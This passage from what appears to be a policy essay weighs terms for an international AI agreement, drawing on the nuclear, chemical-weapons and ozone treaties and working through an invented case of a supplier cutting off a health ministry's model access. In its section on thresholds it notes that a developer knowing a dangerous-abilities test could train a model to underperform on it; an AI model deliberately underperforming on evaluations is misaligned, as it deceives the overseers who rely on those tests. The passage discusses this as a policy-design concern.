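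The disarmament promise has caused more resentment, since none of the five powers has given up its weapons. The treaty's review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises regardless, IPS reported.

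The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats its parties more equally. All of them renounce chemical weapons, and those that declared stocks had to destroy them by a fixed date. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

The convention's promise of trade has worked less well. Article XI forbids parties to restrict peaceful trade in chemicals in ways "incompatible" with the convention, but in practice each state judges its own restrictions. The suppliers in the Australia Group have therefore kept their export controls. The group consists of 42 states and the European Union, and each member makes its own licensing decisions (Australia Group, 2026). Australia's representative defended the controls as a way to sustain legitimate trade (*Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*). Many developing countries disagree. The EU Non-Proliferation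 and Disarmament Consortium (2025) reports that they have renewed their criticism of all the supplier groups, notably in three General Assembly resolutions.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offered developing countries the most concrete terms. They got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to which richer countries contribute on the UN's scale of assessments, and China and India joined only after that. Countries also had a reason not to stay out, because Article 4 bans trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties.

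The Multilateral Fund has provided $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Ozone Secretariat says the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. But donors have lately become less generous. Experts estimated that the fund needed $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The Secretariat calls this amount adequate.

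The protocol is an imperfect template for an AI agreement. Its fund pays for safer substitutes for the chemicals it restricts, whereas recipients of AI may want the models that suppliers consider dangerous.

### AI proposals that offer access

Several AI proposals follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in offering trade to states that accept safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organization would certify that states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", which would limit the export of chips to any state that does not comply with safeguards.

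*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, and proposes limits on training for every party, including the United States and China.

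Other proposals would share AI's benefits directly. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

| Proposal | What a recipient state would get | What it would have to accept |
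|---|---|---|
| Certification | Trade with other certified states | Common standards and outside checks on them |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Access to advanced chips | Safeguards on their use |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Presumed approval when it buys chips from another party | Limits on training and monitored data centres |
| Benefit sharing | Resources, use of models or a share of profits | Whatever conditions the suppliers attach |
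| Development funds | Money for research, infrastructure and public data | The funds' conditions |

Under certification, unlike under the American diffusion rule, states would know how to qualify. But a ban on trade with uncertified states would not oblige suppliers to sell to certified ones, so a certified state could still be refused for political reasons. The presumption of approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues comes closer to such an obligation, but it covers only chips. A party could buy the equipment for making them only if the United States and China both agreed, so recipients could use AI but would struggle to become suppliers.

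### Duties on suppliers' own development

Limiting what suppliers may develop would answer the complaint that suppliers restrict only their customers. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training runs as large as some that suppliers had already completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that this would mean giving up useful abilities and the American lead in AI.

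A lighter duty would require developers to test and secure their strongest models before using them internally, and to let foreign inspectors check that they had done so. This would make the agreement safer, but it would slow development, and inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. The American and Chinese governments and their leading companies would resist it.

The older treaties suggest that such duties need dates and quantities. The chemical weapons deadlines slipped by years, but everyone could see that the United States had missed them. The nuclear powers' duty to negotiate "in good faith" has no deadline, so they can always say that they are keeping it.

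### Measurable thresholds

A published numerical limit would address the complaint about subjective criteria, since a recipient could check in advance whether a model or chip order exceeded it. Security agencies would probably resist, because secret criteria leave them free to act on suspicion. Recipients that expected to fail a common test might resist too.

Limits on training computation go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could in two years use 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, so the same limit would allow much more dangerous models. Their draft therefore lets the head of a technical body change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve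 it.

A test of dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly than the amount of computing power used to train a model does. But a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The agreement could make the method and the pass mark public but keep the questions secret.

Neither number shows what a particular customer will do. A hospital and a weapons laboratory may want the same model, so the supplier state would still have to judge the user. Thresholds would at least limit that judgement to models that exceed them.

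### Notice, written reasons and an independent panel

Requiring written reasons for refusals would help against both vague criteria and political refusals, and it would take little effort. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party at most ten days to answer a request to clarify a suspected breach. Scher and colleagues shorten this to 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an explanation. An AI agreement could apply the same deadlines to refusals. Intelligence agencies would object unless the reasons were confidential.

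Requiring suppliers to give advance notice before cutting off access is riskier than requiring them to give reasons, because someone planning a cyberattack could carry it out during the notice period. Suppliers would need an emergency exception that lets them cut off access first and explain afterwards. To keep them from calling every refusal an emergency, each use of the exception could expire after 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it.

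With the panel in place, the supplier would no longer be the sole judge. The panel could do more than the one Indonesia proposed for arms, because it could repeat the tests on an AI model within days. One way to choose its members would be to follow the Montreal Protocol's fund, whose executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. When the committee votes, a decision needs a majority in each group.

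The panel should decide only whether a refusal meets the agreement's criteria. It should not order anyone to supply a model, because a mistaken order could give a dangerous model to someone who would misuse it. Even this limited panel would create some danger, because its experts would see sensitive models and intelligence. Testing models on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk of theft. The United States would be the most likely to oppose the panel, given its refusal to let the World Trade Organization review its security decisions.

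### Access already paid for

India's fear of cancelled contracts calls for a different term. An agreement could require a supplier state that refuses further supply to let existing services run for a fixed period, such as 90 days, except in an emergency. In an emergency, the company could switch customers to an older, weaker model. If the refusal turned out to be unjustified, the supplier state would compensate customers for the unused service and the cost of moving to another one. The state should pay rather than the company because the company cannot disobey its government.

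A user the supplier has begun to distrust may keep a useful tool for three months, which is a safety risk. Finance ministries would resist open-ended liability, so suppliers would probably demand a cap on compensation.

Some safety measures would leave recipients worse off. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties worried about withdrawals could use chips that need several states' approval to keep working. Their draft also permits mechanisms that would let the United States and China disable chips whose use they could not verify. These measures would make a recipient that owns its chips as dependent on suppliers as the user of a hosted model. An agreement that included them would need to specify who may switch chips off, what evidence they need, and who pays for a mistake.

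### Assistance that suppliers fund

Assistance to recipients would answer the complaint that suppliers profit from an agreement while recipients pay to comply with it. Money is the safest form of help for suppliers to give, followed by access to hosted models. Chips and downloadable models give recipients the most independence, so recipients and suppliers will often prefer different forms of help.

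Politics will also influence who receives AI's benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that rivalry between the United States and China already affects how they spread. Compulsory contributions and a jointly run fund would make it harder for either country to reward its friends.

If suppliers sold $300 billion of chips, computing services and model access a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million a year, compared with about $232 million a year for the ozone fund in its next three-year period. Companies would resist the levy, and governments might later cut it, judging by the ozone fund's recent negotiations.

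The money could do a lot without the newest models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel said in November 2026 that countries can adapt open models or build narrower systems for particular tasks. The panel thought data was the scarcest investment and the most reusable. A fund that paid for usable medical records or language data would spread few dangerous abilities.

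### Entry into force and voting

The Arms Trade Treaty does not bind the United States or Russia. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by taking effect only once the main suppliers had joined. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition. To take effect, it needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. It still took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption.

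This would be harder for AI because supply is so concentrated. Under a two-thirds rule, any state with more than a third of supply has a veto, since the others cannot reach the threshold without it. The United States would almost certainly have one. One compromise would let the agreement start early but suspend recipients' duties until the main suppliers accept theirs. Governments that want quick controls would resist this because it would leave a gap in safety.

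The choice between consensus and voting involves a similar trade-off, because consensus would give every supplier a veto. The president of the 2026 nuclear conference, Do Hung Viet, aimed to make everyone "equally unhappy", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Viet wrote four versions of the outcome document but still failed to get agreement.

Scher and colleagues propose a process for amending their agreement quickly. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto, and amendments would take effect once the council agreed. Other parties could only recommend changes. Recipients would have good reason to say this favours suppliers, even though the agreement would restrict suppliers too.

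The Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening its controls is a better compromise. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Their decision binds all parties. For AI, the two groups could be suppliers and recipients. Either group could still block a change, so the agreement would also need the 30-day emergency power. Negotiators should agree on the voting rule at the start, whatever it is, to avoid a dispute over procedure like the one in 2013.

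### One refusal under two agreements

Suppose that a health ministry pays a foreign company $24 million for two years' use of a hosted model in its hospitals and a vaccine laboratory. After six months, the supplier state orders the company to cut the ministry off, because the model could help someone at the laboratory make a virus more dangerous. (The case and its figures are invented.)

| Step | Agreement modelled on the Arms Trade Treaty | Agreement with the terms above |
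|---|---|---|
| First day | The hospitals and the laboratory lose the model | The laboratory loses it under the emergency exception, and the hospitals switch to an older version |
| Reasons | The supplier state need not give any | Notice within 36 hours and confidential reasons within five days |
| Criterion | An undefined "overriding risk" | A score above 50 on an agreed test of dangerous biological skills, together with weak checks on users |
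| Review | Talks, then arbitration only if both states agree | The panel repeats the test and reports within 30 days |
| Money | The company claims force majeure and may refund the $18 million for unused months | The supplier state pays up to $23 million if the refusal was unjustified |

Under the first agreement, the ministry may never learn whether the problem was the laboratory's security or its government's foreign policy. Without knowing that, it cannot fix the problem, and it may instead download an open model, which the supplier state cannot monitor.

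Under the second agreement, the supplier state reports that the model scored 62 and that the laboratory does not record who uses it. If the panel measures 60 and confirms that the records are missing, the refusal stands. The ministry then knows what to change and can use money from the fund to install proper checks and apply again, though it has no guarantee of success.

If the panel measures 43, the refusal does not meet the criterion. The supplier state can restore access or keep refusing under its own policy. If it keeps refusing, it must pay $18 million for the 18 unused months and, say, $5 million for the ministry's move to another system.

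The terms work worst when the supplier has secret evidence. Suppose the model scores 43, but a spy has reported that the laboratory is working on weapons. The supplier state may be unable to show the panel this report without exposing the spy. It can still refuse to supply the laboratory, but it may then have to compensate a government that is secretly building weapons. Letting one security-cleared panel member see the evidence would help only if both states trusted that person.

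### The case for fewer guarantees

Critics of such terms could reply that giving recipients access is itself dangerous. Suppose each state with a copy of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance a year of losing it to thieves or misusing it. The chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 10% with ten such states (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Good procedures in each state would not remove this problem, because the total risk grows with the number of copies.

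Nuclear history supports the worry. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A treaty that guaranteed access to the most capable models could lead to similar diversion much faster, since copying a model is far easier than building a bomb.

This is a strong argument against a right to receive dangerous models, but a much weaker one against requiring reasons, review and refunds, because none of these forces a supplier to hand over a model. They could still reduce safety somewhat, since a government that must pay $23 million for an unjustified refusal may approve a doubtful customer instead. The cap on compensation should therefore be low enough that a supplier with serious doubts would still refuse.

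The other argument for fewer guarantees is that states could reach an agreement faster. The Australia Group began coordinating controls on chemical exports in 1985 with 15 participants, 12 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. AI changes much faster than chemistry did, and two or three governments could control most of the supply of advanced models and chips. If those governments first had to negotiate a fund, a panel and a voting rule with 190 others, the agreement might come too late to prevent a disaster.

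A small group of suppliers could start by restricting their own AI development, which wouldn't require recipients' consent. They could add the terms on access later, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did when they created their fund three years after adopting the treaty. Recipients would have reason to doubt a promise of later terms, since the nuclear powers have been promising disarmament since 1970. The suppliers could make their promise more credible by agreeing that their export controls on recipients would lapse on a fixed date unless the wider agreement was in force by then. But if the talks failed, the controls would end even for models that were still dangerous.
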